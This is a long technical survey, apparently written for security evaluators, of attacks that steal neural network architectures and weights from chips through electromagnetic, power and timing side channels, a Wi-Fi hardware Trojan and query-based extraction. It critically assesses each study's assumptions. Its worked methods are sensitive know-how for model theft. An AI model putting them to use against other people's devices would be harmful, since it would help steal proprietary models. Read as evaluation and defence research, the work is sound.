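Assuming that the attacker knows the model's architecture is often harmless. Carlini and colleagues note that most deployed models use one of a few architectures, and a developer who adapts a published design has little of it to keep secret. If the design is secret, the attacker has to recover it first.

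TPUXtract identifies a model's layers from the electromagnetic signals of Google's Edge TPU, a commercial chip for running neural networks in small devices. Each layer produces a pattern that depends on its type and its settings, such as the number and size of its filters. Kurian and colleagues list 5,528 possible combinations of type and settings. They build a small model for each one, run it on the chip, and check which recording best matches the beginning of the victim model's recording. Once they have identified the first layer, they include it in all their test models and repeat the comparison for the second.

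This order matters because a layer's pattern also depends on how much data it receives. The same pooling layer, which shrinks an image by summarising small patches, produces a different pattern after a convolutional layer with 8 filters than after one with 32. Trying all combinations of two layers at once would take about 30 million test models, whereas working through them in order takes about 11,000.

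The reported accuracy of 99.91 per cent is an average over 18 real vision models. The attack made no errors on 14 of them, and its errors on the other four were small. In one, it found 963 neurons in a layer that had 965. But in 17 of the 18 models, some layers combine the outputs of two or more earlier ones, and the trace does not directly show which. To get the accuracy figure, the researchers assumed that the attacker would guess these connections correctly.

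They propose a way to find the connections of layers that add two inputs together. The attacker sets the parameters of earlier layers to zero, one layer at a time, and watches for a weaker signal. This requires tampering with the victim model, which they left out of scope, and it fails for layers that place two inputs side by side. A wrong guess about a connection did not affect the identification of later layers, so the thief would still get the right list of layers, with some doubtful connections between them.

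The victim model and the attacker's test models also ran on the same development board. Kurian and colleagues assume that the attacker can load models at will, but a finished product may refuse any model that lacks the manufacturer's signature. The attacker would then have to prepare on a separate board, and the patterns might not carry over to the product.

ModelSpy, built by Xiao and colleagues, requires no physical contact with the target hardware. A graphics processor gives off radio signals from components such as its memory clock. The strength of these signals changes whenever a network reads or writes memory, and different layers access memory with different timing. The researchers trained a neural network to infer the target network's list of layers from these changes. Software can gather internal memory records automatically, whereas emissions are tedious to collect and label, so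 the researchers first trained it on memory records from 2,300 architectures and then on emissions from another 260.

In tests on a further 260 architectures, using five consumer graphics cards, ModelSpy was 97.6 per cent accurate in identifying layers and 94.0 per cent accurate in estimating their settings. The first figure is the share of moments in the recording to which ModelSpy assigned the correct layer type, so longer-running layers count for more. If convolutions took up 95 per cent of the running time, a system that identified only the convolutions correctly would still score 95 per cent.

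Xiao and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the list of layers, divided by the true number of layers. The average was 0.14, or about one correction for every seven layers. For ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network, it was 0.20. At these error rates, a thief who followed ModelSpy's list would usually build a network similar to the victim's but not identical to it.

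The 97.6 per cent also comes from recordings at one metre, without a wall. Behind glass, wood or concrete, ModelSpy identified the layer correctly at about 96 per cent of moments and estimated 86 to 88 per cent of the settings correctly. Walls made little difference, since the one card used in these tests scored 97.1 and 88.4 per cent without them. Accuracy in identifying layers fell with distance, to 86.7 per cent at five metres and 42.3 per cent at seven.

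ModelSpy's accuracy depended more on knowledge of the target's equipment than on the wall. When the researchers trained it on a card of one generation and tested it on another, the layer figure averaged 70.5 per cent. It fell to 66.9 per cent when they trained on models running in one software library, PyTorch, and tested on models running in another, TensorFlow. Training on both libraries removed most of that loss, so an attacker with enough time can prepare for several possibilities.

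Much of this may not apply to embedded models. The tests used desktop cards that processed 64 or more images at once, which prolongs each layer's signal. A camera usually handles one image at a time, on a chip that draws far less power, and Xiao and colleagues found that very short layers were already hard to recognise. ModelSpy is better evidence of a threat to a developer's office than to a sensor. The method also cannot recover the weights, training data or source code, as Popular Science notes.

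Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recover the layer sizes and the parameters together through queries, without a hardware attack. They guess the width of a layer, begin to extract the parameters as if the guess were right, and look for signs that it was wrong. If a layer has 8 neurons and the attacker assumes 10, the weights he calculates for the next layer end in two zeros, because two of the assumed neurons do not exist. He can then count the zeros and correct the guess.

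The attack by Shen and colleagues works on fully connected ReLU networks and needs the raw output, so it would fail against a camera that only opens a door. Within those limits, they argue that keeping the architecture secret is not a promising protection. For most parameter attacks, an evaluator can reasonably assume that the attacker knows the architecture, as long as the evaluation includes the effort of finding it when the design is unusual. On the Edge TPU, finding the architecture of a 28-layer network would take about three and a half days of measurement and computing.

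### An attacker in the supply chain

In Barbaza and colleagues' Wi-Fi attack, the hardware Trojan is already in the chip when the victim loads the model. The attacker can therefore prepare before the model exists, and every device with the altered chip leaks whatever model its owner installs.

Each Wi-Fi frame begins with a signal that helps the receiver to synchronise. The Trojan uses eight of this signal's frequency components to carry a byte of weights, weakening a component slightly to send a 1 and leaving it alone to send a 0. The thief's receiver compares these eight components with four others that the Trojan never changes. An ordinary receiver discards the opening signal after use, and the researchers measured no extra errors in the victim's own communication at the amount of weakening they chose.

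They tried two versions of LeNet-5 (an image classifier for handwritten digits), an object detector, a spiking network that recognises gestures (its neurons communicate in brief pulses), and MobileNetV3-Large (an image classifier for phones). The third column of the table gives the times they calculated for one complete transmission, assuming that the device sends full-sized frames continuously, which leaks about 3,100 bytes per second. The last column gives the times for a device that sends one frame per second.

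| Model | Size of the weights | Continuous traffic | One frame per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 8-bit | 61 kilobytes | 20 seconds | 17 hours |
| LeNet-5, 32-bit | 247 kilobytes | 79 seconds | 3 days |
| YOLO11n object detector | 10.5 megabytes | 56 minutes | 4 months |
| Gesture network | 17.0 megabytes | 1 hour 31 minutes | 6 and a half months |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 21.9 megabytes | 1 hour 58 minutes | 8 months |

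A camera that streams video could leak a sizeable model in an afternoon, while a sensor that reports occasionally would need most of a year. The thief would also have to stay in range, or leave a receiver there, until the transmission finished.

Radio interference adds errors to the stolen weights. With a strong signal, fewer than one bit in 100 million was wrong, and a single transmission preserved every model's accuracy. With the weakest signal that still supports fast Wi-Fi, about 7 bits in 10,000 were wrong, which would be about 120,000 errors in MobileNetV3-Large, and its accuracy collapsed. The thief can correct errors by collecting the weights several times and keeping the most common value for each bit. Nine transmissions were enough to restore all the models, which for MobileNetV3-Large means nearly 18 hours of continuous traffic.

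The 8-bit version of LeNet-5 kept its accuracy even with the weak signal, although about 340 of its bits would be wrong at that error rate. A thief would therefore have a working copy without recovering every bit correctly. Much of this resilience comes from the format of the weights. In the usual 32-bit format, one wrong bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into a number with 39 digits, whereas one wrong bit in an 8-bit integer can shift it by at most half its range.

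Barbaza and colleagues mention adversarial inputs as one motive for theft, but they judge the stolen models by task accuracy. Their results are therefore better evidence that an attacker can steal a working copy than that the copy behaves like the original. They also assume that all 22 megabytes of weights are in on-chip memory, which seems unlikely in a small device.

For most products, this threat model matters only if the buyer has reason to distrust the chip's maker. In that case, locks and seals on the finished device won't help, because the leak is already inside the device.

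### Rating the attack potential

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, provide a common scale for such different demands, called attack potential. The evaluator awards points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that an attack requires, and a higher total means a harder attack. The points come from the official table for the type of product, so the evaluator has to establish the facts behind each factor. TPUXtract is a useful example because Kurian and colleagues describe their resources in detail.

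The time required depends on the depth of the network. At three hours per layer, a model with 28 layers takes 84 hours, and the largest model the researchers tested, with 242 layers, takes about 30 days. Nearly all of this work is automatic, and they suggest shortening it by trying the most likely layers first. Inventing the method takes additional time, but only for whoever does it first.

Inventing the attack took specialists in side-channel analysis, who had to find the chip's operating frequency, locate where it leaks and devise a way to align the recordings. Repeating it with finished software would take less skill, though still enough to run a measurement laboratory. As with Katze's flaw in the Nvidia startup code, the rating should fall once somebody publishes working tools.

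The attacker needs little confidential knowledge, so this requirement would add little to the total. Google does not disclose the chip's internal design, but the public compiler and the board's public data sheet were enough.

The researchers used a sensitive electromagnetic probe on a motorised table, a high-end oscilloscope and devices that recognise a pattern in the signal as it arrives. A laboratory can buy all of these, but few people outside laboratories own them.

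Access is the hardest factor to rate, because it depends on the product. On the development board, the attacker could keep the device as long as he liked, start the model whenever he wanted, and load thousands of his own models. On a product that accepts only signed models, he would first have to break that protection, which might be harder than the rest of the attack. If patterns recorded on a development board matched those of the product, he would need the target device only long enough to record the victim model. An evaluator should test whether the patterns match before awarding points for access.

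The resulting total would also cover only the theft of an architecture. Stealing the parameters requires a second attack with its own time, skill and equipment, so an evaluator who used TPUXtract's rating for the theft of the whole model would underestimate how difficult that theft is.

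## Judge what can be recovered from small devices

A microcontroller, the small processor inside a sensor or household appliance, usually runs a neural network in software, one multiplication at a time. Parameters are easiest to measure on these devices because the signals don't mix as they do in an accelerator with many arithmetic units. Some published attacks recovered a single weight exactly, and others recovered a whole network approximately. They usually relied on help that a thief would not necessarily have.

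### Correlation power analysis on one weight

A chip's power draw depends partly on how many of the bits it is handling are 1. This count, the Hamming weight, is a common leakage model for microcontrollers. Correlation power analysis can use this model to test guesses at a secret network weight against power traces recorded with known inputs.

Suppose the chip multiplies the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5 by a secret weight of 3. The products are 3, 6, 9 and 15, or 11, 110, 1001 and 1111 in binary, so they have 2, 2, 2 and 4 bits set. If the leakage model holds, the power draw during the multiplication is about the same in the first three traces and different in the fourth. The attacker works out the bit counts that each guessed weight would produce and correlates them with the measurements. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

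| Guess | Products | Bits set to 1 | Correlation without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 15 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 15, 25 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 6, 12, 18, 30 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1.00 |

If the weight were 5, the third trace would stand out most. It doesn't, so the attacker rejects that guess. But 6 fits just as well as the true weight, 3. Doubling a whole number only adds a zero to the end of its binary form, so 3 and 6 produce the same count of 1s for every input, unless a product is too large for the chip's register. Collecting more traces reduces measurement noise but can't help the attacker tell 3 from 6.

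The attacker has to look at a later step instead. If the input is 1 and the chip next adds 1 to the product, a weight of 3 gives 4 (one bit set), while a weight of 6 gives 7 (three bits set).

Most of the attacks below target 32-bit floating-point weights, which consist of a sign bit, 8 bits for a power of two (the exponent) and 23 bits for the digits (the mantissa). Doubling such a number changes its exponent, so guesses 3 and 6 no longer tie, although guess 6 still has a correlation of 0.94 over these four inputs. The number of candidates is a harder problem. About 2 billion different floating-point values lie between −2 and 2, and neighbouring values produce almost identical predictions.

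### The attacks of 2018 to 2022

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) avoided this search in *CSI Neural Network*, the preprint of the CSI NN attack, by accepting low precision. They tested only weights 0.01 apart, which leaves about 400 candidates between −2 and 2. The attacker must know the inputs but doesn't have to choose them, and needs no training data. He recovers one neuron at a time, then uses the completed layer's calculated outputs as the known inputs of the next layer. He also learns the architecture, because the correlations show whether a neuron belongs to the current layer or the next, and the running time reveals the type of activation function.

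*A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) reports that the copy's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.01 per cent for a network that reads handwritten digits and by 0.36 per cent for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10. The average error in the digit network's weights was 0.0025. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 alone causes an average error of that size, so the attack probably found the right candidate for nearly every weight.

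Such a copy would satisfy a competitor, but a fraudster can't tell from the accuracy figures whether it makes the same mistakes as the original. Joud and colleagues point out gaps besides the missing biases. Batina and colleagues demonstrated the weight recovery mainly on an ATmega328P, a simple 8-bit chip whose package they had opened. They also report results on a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, but don't explain how they adapted the weight recovery to it.

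In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) recovered parameters from running times on the ATmega328P, an ARM Cortex-M0+ and a custom RISC-V chip. None of these chips has a floating-point unit, so they multiply floating-point numbers in software, and on the ATmega328P the time taken depends on the mantissas of both numbers. Over a range of inputs, each weight mantissa (truncated to 7 bits) produced a different list of times. An attacker with a table of these lists can look up an unknown weight's mantissa with an error below 1 per cent.

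The attacker recovers the exponents by timing ReLU, which ran faster for positive totals than for negative ones. In one worked example, a neuron has five weights and a bias of about −50.9. With the other inputs at 0, the attacker raises the first input from 0 to 255 and sees the total turn positive at 196, so the bias is about −196 times the first weight. The second weight is negative, so raising the second input alone can't turn the total positive. The attacker therefore holds the first input at 255, which makes the total positive, and raises the second input until the total turns negative at 74. This gives the second weight relative to the first.

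All six recovered parameters were four times their true values, to within half a per cent. As with the doubled neuron in the previous section, this common factor doesn't matter.

Maji and colleagues also recovered networks with fixed-point and binary weights. They assume that the attacker controls every input, already knows the layer structure and can tell the operations apart in the trace, and that the chip's other circuits are idle during the calculation. The timing differences largely disappear if the chip has a floating-point unit and the ReLU code always takes the same time.

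The scan-chain attack by Potluri and Aysu assumes an attacker with much better access, an outside company that tests chips for manufacturers. The company can use the debug port and has worked out where each stored value appears in the chain, so it reads the ReLU outputs directly. To find a weight, it raises one input slightly and divides the change in the output by the change in the input.

This works only when the neuron is switched on. In one example with a weight of 0.0385 and a bias of −0.0236, the output stays at 0 until the input exceeds 0.61, so the attacker starts from an input of 1.4. In later layers, changing one input affects many neurons at once, and the attacker must search for inputs that keep the chosen neurons on and the others off.

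Potluri and Aysu recovered the weights and biases of fully connected ReLU networks whose structure they already knew. On average, their parameters were about 1.7 million times more accurate than those from the query attack by Carlini and colleagues, and their attack needed about 90 times fewer queries. But they describe the work as a theoretical foundation and apply it to accelerator designs, not to software on a microcontroller. The attack matters for a product if the test port still works after manufacture or if the owner doesn't trust the testing company.

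In 2022, Joud and colleagues returned to correlation analysis and tried to recover weights at full precision from a faster chip, an ARM Cortex-M7 with a floating-point unit. They measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions without opening its package, and they didn't need the model's outputs. For a single multiplication, the error in the recovered weight could be as small as the number format allows.

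The researchers do not claim to have recovered a complete network, and they explain why recovering one weight accurately isn't enough. An error in one weight gives the attacker a wrong value for that neuron's output. The attacker's predictions for the next layer then use a wrong input, and the errors grow from layer to layer. The researchers also leave recovering the biases as an open problem. The chip adds a bias instead of multiplying it by an input, so the method for weights doesn't carry over directly.

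The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers wrote the inference program and compiled it without optimisation, so the chip wrote every product to memory. They averaged each trace over 50 runs. They also assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can feed the network any input and owns a clone of the device to help find the right moment in the trace.

### One weight, to the last bit

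In *Guess My Weight* (October 2026), Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues recovered all 32 bits of a floating-point weight from the power draw of an ARM Cortex-M4. They used a template attack, in which the attacker first studies an open device to learn what the signal looks like for each number of set bits. They recorded 50,000 traces with 500 random sets of weights. To avoid testing billions of candidates, they first searched using only the leading bits and finally compared neighbouring values on all 32 bits.

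The researchers tried to recover only one of the target network's 67 weights, which they had set to 1.43. With 171 traces of the network, the attack found the weight's exact value in 99 per cent of attempts, and with 263 or more it always did.

Fillo and colleagues chose the easiest weight to recover. It is used in the first multiplication of every run, so the attacker knows when to look and can choose the number it is multiplied by. A weight in a later layer is multiplied by a value that the attacker can calculate only after recovering the earlier layers. The biases were all zero, so the study doesn't address recovering them either. The researchers also prepared and carried out the attack on the same physical board, whereas a thief would normally prepare on one unit and attack another, whose signals may differ slightly. The firmware did its multiplications in software, although the chip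 has a floating-point unit.

The study shows that an attacker can steal a 32-bit weight despite its precision. CSI NN's average error of 0.0025 suggests that an attacker who only wants a working copy doesn't need that much precision. It matters more when the attacker has to recover many layers, because small errors accumulate.

### Weights from the moment a neuron switches on

In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) calculate the weights without measuring them. They use electromagnetic traces only to find out whether a neuron is on (its total input is positive) or off, and work out the weights from that. The attacker knows the architecture, controls the inputs and sees only the final label, but needs neither training data nor an open device.

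The example neuron from the first section has weights 0.5, −0.4 and 1.5 and a bias of 0.3. With the first and third inputs at 0, it is on when the second input is 0 and off when it is 5. The attacker tries the midpoint, 2.5, and finds the neuron off. It is also off at 1.25, but on at 0.625. The attacker keeps halving the interval and closes in on 0.75, where the total is zero. The same search on each of the other two inputs, with the remaining inputs at 0, gives −0.6 for the first and −0.2 for the third.

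At each of these points, the weight times the input plus the bias equals zero. If the attacker sets the first weight to 1, the bias must be 0.6, the second weight −0.6 / 0.75 = −0.8, and the third 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. These values are twice the true parameters.

In general, the inputs at which a neuron's total is zero form a flat surface (a plane for three inputs). The attacker needs about as many points on this surface as the neuron has parameters, and the points don't have to lie on the axes. Solving a system of linear equations then gives the weights and bias up to a common factor.

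The attacker can't tell from the surface which side turns the neuron on. Parameters of −1, 0.8, −3 and −0.6 give the same surface as the real ones, but the neuron would be on exactly when the real one is off. For a layer of 256 neurons, this would leave 2^256 combinations of signs. However, the traces also show whether two neurons are in the same state, so once the attacker assumes a side for one neuron, the rest follow. If the assumption is wrong, the attacker calculates the wrong outputs for this layer, and the equations for the next layer don't fit. The attacker then reverses all the signs in the layer at once.

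The attacker repeats this layer by layer. Pooling layers have no parameters, so he only has to calculate their output. Neurons that almost never change state, or that have an input that is nearly always zero, can take up to ten times as many runs. Coqueret and colleagues recover most of them using the equations for the next layer. The attacker doesn't need the weights of a neuron that is practically always off, because he can replace it with a constant zero.

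The chip in their experiments was an ARM Cortex-M7 running X-Cube-AI, the manufacturer STMicroelectronics' software for putting networks on its chips. Its ReLU code takes the same time for positive and negative totals, which is the fix that Maji and colleagues recommended against the timing attack. But it does this with a 32-bit mask that is either all 1s or all 0s, the largest possible difference between two 32-bit values under the Hamming-weight model. A probe can pick up this difference, and a clustering program sorted the traces into two groups without being told which neurons were on.

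Coqueret and colleagues released the work in 2024. The April 2026 version, a minor revision of their article in *Transactions on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems* (TCHES), gives the same main figures of 93.2 per cent fidelity for the largest network and 88.4 per cent for a shortened MobileNetV1.

| Network | Parameters | Runs of the victim model | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers | 2,059 | 142,000 | 99.5% |
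| Fully connected, 4 hidden layers | 935,370 | 77 million | 97.2% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNetV1 | 5,234 | 397,000 | 88.4% |

The number of runs grows roughly with the number of parameters, at about 39 runs per parameter for the largest network and 76 for MobileNet. But in the label-only query attack described in the previous section, every additional neuron doubles the work. On the smallest network in the table, the side channel reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 41.

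The MobileNet result is the weakest, although that network has few parameters. The copy gave a different answer from the victim on 1,160 of the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images. Most of these differences come from the last layer, which has no ReLU and therefore no switching point to find. Coqueret and colleagues trained a substitute for this layer on the inputs and labels they had already collected. When they combined the victim's real last layer with the recovered layers, fidelity rose to 99.56 per cent, or 44 different answers.

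Errors also build up with depth, as Joud and colleagues had warned. The largest error in a MobileNet weight was about 0.000002 in the first layer and 0.05 in the last hidden layer. In the network with 1.7 million parameters, at least one hidden weight was wrong by about 4.9. The copy still agreed with the victim on 93.2 per cent of images, but it was clearly not functionally equivalent.

For comparison, the researchers trained a copy of MobileNet on the same inputs and labels without the traces, and it reached a fidelity of only 21.1 per cent. This is a weak version of a query attack because random inputs are poor training material, and a thief with suitable photographs would do better. The researchers also used their recovered copies to prepare adversarial inputs.

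### What the fidelity figures assume

The fidelity figures come from an idealised attack, in which Coqueret and colleagues assumed that a single trace is always enough to tell whether a neuron is on. When they measured this on 12 neurons, the result from a single trace was correct 85.9 per cent of the time.

Finding one point on a neuron's surface takes about 40 such readings, and one mistake can put the point in the wrong place. If each reading has an 85.9 per cent chance of being correct, only 0.2 per cent of the points would be right. The attacker can repeat each reading and take the majority answer. The researchers calculated that using 13 traces per reading would raise the success rate to 99.9 per cent and the share of correct points to 96.1 per cent.

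Even that may not be enough for a large layer. Each neuron in the first layer of the largest network has 3,072 weights and a bias, so about 120 of its 3,073 points would still be wrong, and ordinary equation-solving works poorly with so many bad points. The researchers suggest solving the equations on many subsets of the points and discarding the points that don't fit, but they have not tested this. The other option is to take more traces. With 31 per reading, about one neuron in ten would still have a wrong point, if the errors are independent.

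If the device runs the model 100 times per second and each reading takes 13 traces, recovering the shortened MobileNet would take about 14 hours and the largest network about 100 days. With 31 traces per reading, the largest network would take about 240 days. A patient laboratory could therefore recover a small convolutional network, while the 1.7-million-parameter result mainly shows that the mathematics works at that size.

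The board's limited memory is another reason to read the larger figure that way. At 32 bits per parameter, the network takes up about 6.9 megabytes, but the board has 2 megabytes of flash memory, so the network would need extra memory or compression to run there.

### From the laboratory board to a product

These studies show that locking the memory of an ordinary microcontroller is not enough to keep a model secret. The chips tested range from a simple 8-bit microcontroller to the Cortex-M7, which is fast enough for image recognition. The most complete attack worked against the manufacturer's own software, and Coqueret and colleagues point out that any platform using the same ReLU code is a potential target.

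The measurements in these studies come from boards on which the researchers had loaded their own software and networks, so they do not show that anyone can take a complete model from a sealed product. In several of the studies, including those by Maji, Fillo and Coqueret, a trigger signal also marked the relevant part of the calculation. Coqueret and colleagues argue that an attacker could recognise this part by its pattern, which is plausible for a chip that does one thing at a time. But they, like Joud and colleagues, compiled their software without optimisation, which a manufacturer would normally turn on. Optimisation could weaken the leaked signal or merely move it, and only a test on the released firmware would show which.

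Control over the inputs may be a bigger obstacle. With the vibration sensor described earlier, the attacker could disconnect the sensing element and send his own numbers to the microcontroller, but this is harder if the element and the processor share a package. The product may also accept only whole numbers. If the attacker varies one pixel with 256 brightness levels, he can halve the interval only eight times, whereas Coqueret and colleagues used about 40 readings for each point.

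An attack also takes longer on a device that runs the model less often. At one run per second, the 397,000 runs for MobileNet would take four and a half days with perfect readings and two months if each needed 13 traces. Correlation analysis is less affected because, if all the inputs vary, a single set of traces contains every multiplication in the network, and the attacker can in principle use it to recover all the weights. The 263 traces that Fillo and colleagues needed would take less than five minutes to record. An evaluator therefore shouldn't conclude from the Coqueret figures alone that a slow device is safe.

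The largest gap concerns number formats. Many products store weights as 8-bit integers, while Joud, Fillo and Coqueret worked with floating-point numbers. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, which helps an attacker who uses correlation analysis, but integer weights also bring back ties like the one between 3 and 6. For the method based on switching points, Coqueret and colleagues know of no research on the effect of 8-bit weights and call this the most important question for future work. A successful attack on a floating-point network therefore does not show whether an 8-bit product leaks as much or less.

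Hardware attacks may lose some of their advantage over query attacks. Coqueret and colleagues turned to side channels partly because the query attacks they knew of could not handle pooling and other layers that are not fully connected. In *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) propose a method for recovering a convolutional network's parameters from its output labels alone. If the method works on deployed models, an attacker could recover a product's parameters from the labels it shows users, without touching the chip.

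## Judge whether the attacks reach deeper models, in whole or in part

Researchers who copied networks from microcontrollers either worked with small networks or idealised parts of the attack. A product that must recognise hundreds of objects usually needs a deeper network and a faster chip, often a small graphics processor that performs many multiplications at once. The attacker then has more weights to recover from a noisier signal.

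### What the attacks on graphics processors recovered

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) reported what was, to their knowledge, the first recovery of weights from a graphics processor through a physical side channel. They presented the work at USENIX Security in 2025. They attacked a version of EfficientNet, an image classifier, on the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small Nvidia computers for cameras, drones and robots.

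BarraCUDA applies correlation analysis to electromagnetic recordings. This works because even a graphics processor can't add up all of a filter's products in one step, so it keeps a running sum that changes with each new weight or small group of weights. The 16-bit floating-point format has about 35,000 values between −5 and 5, so the attacker can test them all.

The attacker knew the architecture and the inputs, and had a second device with identical hardware to learn when each weight leaks. The weights were random, not trained. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) add in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that BarraCUDA used the true values of all earlier weights and inputs whenever it attacked a new weight. A wrong guess for one weight therefore couldn't cause errors in later guesses, whereas in a real theft it could.

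BarraCUDA's summary lists 9,564 parameters from the first two layers on the Jetson Nano and 316 from the first layer on the Orin Nano. But the text describes extracting "a kernel" (one filter) from the first two layers, and gives detailed results for only a few weights. Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom also worked on BarraCUDA, later reproduced the Jetson Nano attack in simulation. They recovered about 86 per cent of 864 first-layer weights and 76 per cent of 288 second-layer weights exactly, and call this consistent with BarraCUDA's results. BarraCUDA is good evidence that weights in the first two layers leak, but an evaluator shouldn't cite it as the complete theft of either layer.

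Recording took ten days on the Jetson Nano, and aligning the recordings took another day or two. Each weight then needed six minutes of computing, so a million weights would take one machine about 11 years, though a hundred machines could finish in six weeks. Horvath and colleagues judged that stealing a full model was beyond their own computing resources but not those of a well-funded company or state. They also expected that deeper layers would need no more recordings than the first ones, but the later simulations contradict this.

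Weights stored as 8-bit integers needed fewer recordings, but on the Orin Nano the attacker has to guess them four at a time, because one instruction multiplies four weights by four inputs and stores only the total. Each group of four has about 4.3 billion possible combinations. The first layer avoided this because it had only one input channel, so each new total depended on a single unknown weight. For other layers, the researchers proposed inputs that set three of the four values to zero. This worked on a network with only one fully connected layer, where the attacker controls those values directly, but they left open whether it would work deep inside a network.

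In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the circuits that larger networks rely on to multiply whole blocks of numbers. Kraken predicts the combined signal of 16 calculations that apply the same weight to different inputs at the same moment, whereas BarraCUDA predicted the signal of a single calculation and treated the rest as noise.

| | BarraCUDA on Jetson Nano | BarraCUDA on Orin Nano | Kraken on Orin Nano |
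|---|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked | First two | First | First of two |
| Parameters recovered, as reported | 9,564 | 316 | 288 |
| Recordings | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |
| Control of inputs | Known, random | Chosen where several weights share a total | Chosen |

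Kraken's 288 weights are the entire first layer of a small test network. The attacker set three of every four inputs to zero. Qaiss and colleagues note that Kraken, too, assumed knowledge of the previous weights. The paper gives both averages in the table and contrasts them with the "millions" of recordings that BarraCUDA needed. But BarraCUDA averaged 300,000 recordings for 8-bit weights on this chip, so the typical saving is smaller than that contrast suggests, even if Kraken faced harder circuits at a higher clock speed. In one example, combining data from three moments at which the chip used the same weight reduced the number of recordings to about 10,000.

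Parallel hardware makes measurement harder but does not prevent it. When BarraCUDA's target processed 16 images at once, the attack needed only about 500,000 recordings.

### A signal from a language model at one metre

Horvath and colleagues also pointed an antenna at a desktop graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a public language model. They first tested whether the radio signal depended on the weights by keeping one weight fixed in one set of recordings and changing it at random in another. The two sets differed measurably with the antenna 25 centimetres away.

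They then moved the antenna to 100 centimetres, put glass in between, and tried to identify one weight from each of three matrices in the first layer. The card adds eight products before it stores a result. The researchers supplied seven of the eight weights, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. After two million recordings, the true value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

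Without a signal, three ranks this high would occur by chance less than once in ten million attempts. The card therefore appears to leak information about its weights at this distance, unless the researchers chose the best results from a very large number of trials. But the attack identified only one weight outright, and only after they had supplied its seven neighbours. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the signal is not yet practical, so it would be wrong to cite this experiment as the theft of a language model through a window.

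### Why deeper layers are harder

Qaiss and colleagues asked how far correlation analysis could get with noise-free measurements. Their simulated attacker sees either how many bits of each running sum are 1 or how many change when a new sum replaces the old one. He knows the architecture and recovers the weights in order. Unlike the attacker in BarraCUDA, he has to use his own earlier results, including the wrong ones.

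Under these conditions, an attacker can recover a complete key for AES, the standard encryption cipher, from fewer than 10 traces. The following table shows how many traces the attacker needs to build a copy as accurate as the victim model.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Traces without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR10 classifier | 8 | About 550,000 | About 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
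| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

These figures are for an attacker who sees how many bits change. If he sees only the number of bits set to 1, he needs 20,000 traces instead of 5,000 for the small classifier. The copies also aren't exact. Even with 150,000 traces, the attack got some weights wrong in several layers of the small classifier.

One cause is rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits of every result, its running sum is 12.3, and the next input is 0.2. A weight of 0.50 adds 0.100 and a weight of 0.51 adds 0.102, but both sums round to 12.4, so an attacker can't distinguish the two weights by measuring that sum. If the running sum had been zero, the new sums would have been 0.100 and 0.102, which the attacker could have told apart.

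The 16-bit floating-point format has the same weakness because it stores large numbers less precisely than small ones. Consecutive values are about 0.001 apart between 1 and 2, but about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. Running sums tend to grow as the chip adds more products, so later weights in a filter are harder to distinguish from nearby values. Qaiss and colleagues compared each weight with a neighbouring value. The two gave the same running sum for about a quarter of inputs when the weight came first in its filter, for about half when it came second, and for nearly all inputs late in a long sum. The attacker needs many traces to find the few inputs, if any, for which the two values give different sums.

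The other cause is that data vary less in deep layers. An image classifier turns thousands of pixel values into one label and discards detail on the way. Deep in the network, many photographs produce the same few values, often zero, at a neuron's input. Correlation analysis depends on differences between traces, so it can't identify a weight from inputs that hardly change. If an input is always zero, the thief can ignore its weight, because the weight never affects the output. The difficult weights are those that influence the answer but whose inputs take only a few values.

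Real photographs gave the attacker more variety than random pixels and led to fewer errors in nearly every layer. A thief therefore benefits from realistic inputs, which may be hard to get for the vibration sensor and easy for a camera. Testing the attack on random weights is also misleading, because it failed in the deeper layers of both untrained networks but got much further into a trained one. When the simulated network's weights were drawn evenly between −5 and 5, as in BarraCUDA, its values grew so large that from the fourth layer on they exceeded what the 16-bit format can store. With the usual random starting weights for training, the values shrank towards zero.

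Convolutional layers apply the same weights at many positions in the image, so an attacker can look for positions where the input values vary more. Qaiss and colleagues chose, for each weight, the position with the most distinct input values. For VGG-11, 40,000 traces were enough with this method, but not when they always measured the same position.

The attacker also has to determine the signs of the weights. When a layer's inputs are all non-negative, as they are directly after ReLU, reversing the sign of every weight in a filter barely changes the predicted signal. In the small classifier, this affected the last layer, and the attacker needed only a few labelled images to notice that one class always came out wrong. In VGG-11 and ResNet-18, it affects all the deeper layers. The attacker can try both signs and see which gives the better match in the next layer, though noise would make this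 comparison less clear.

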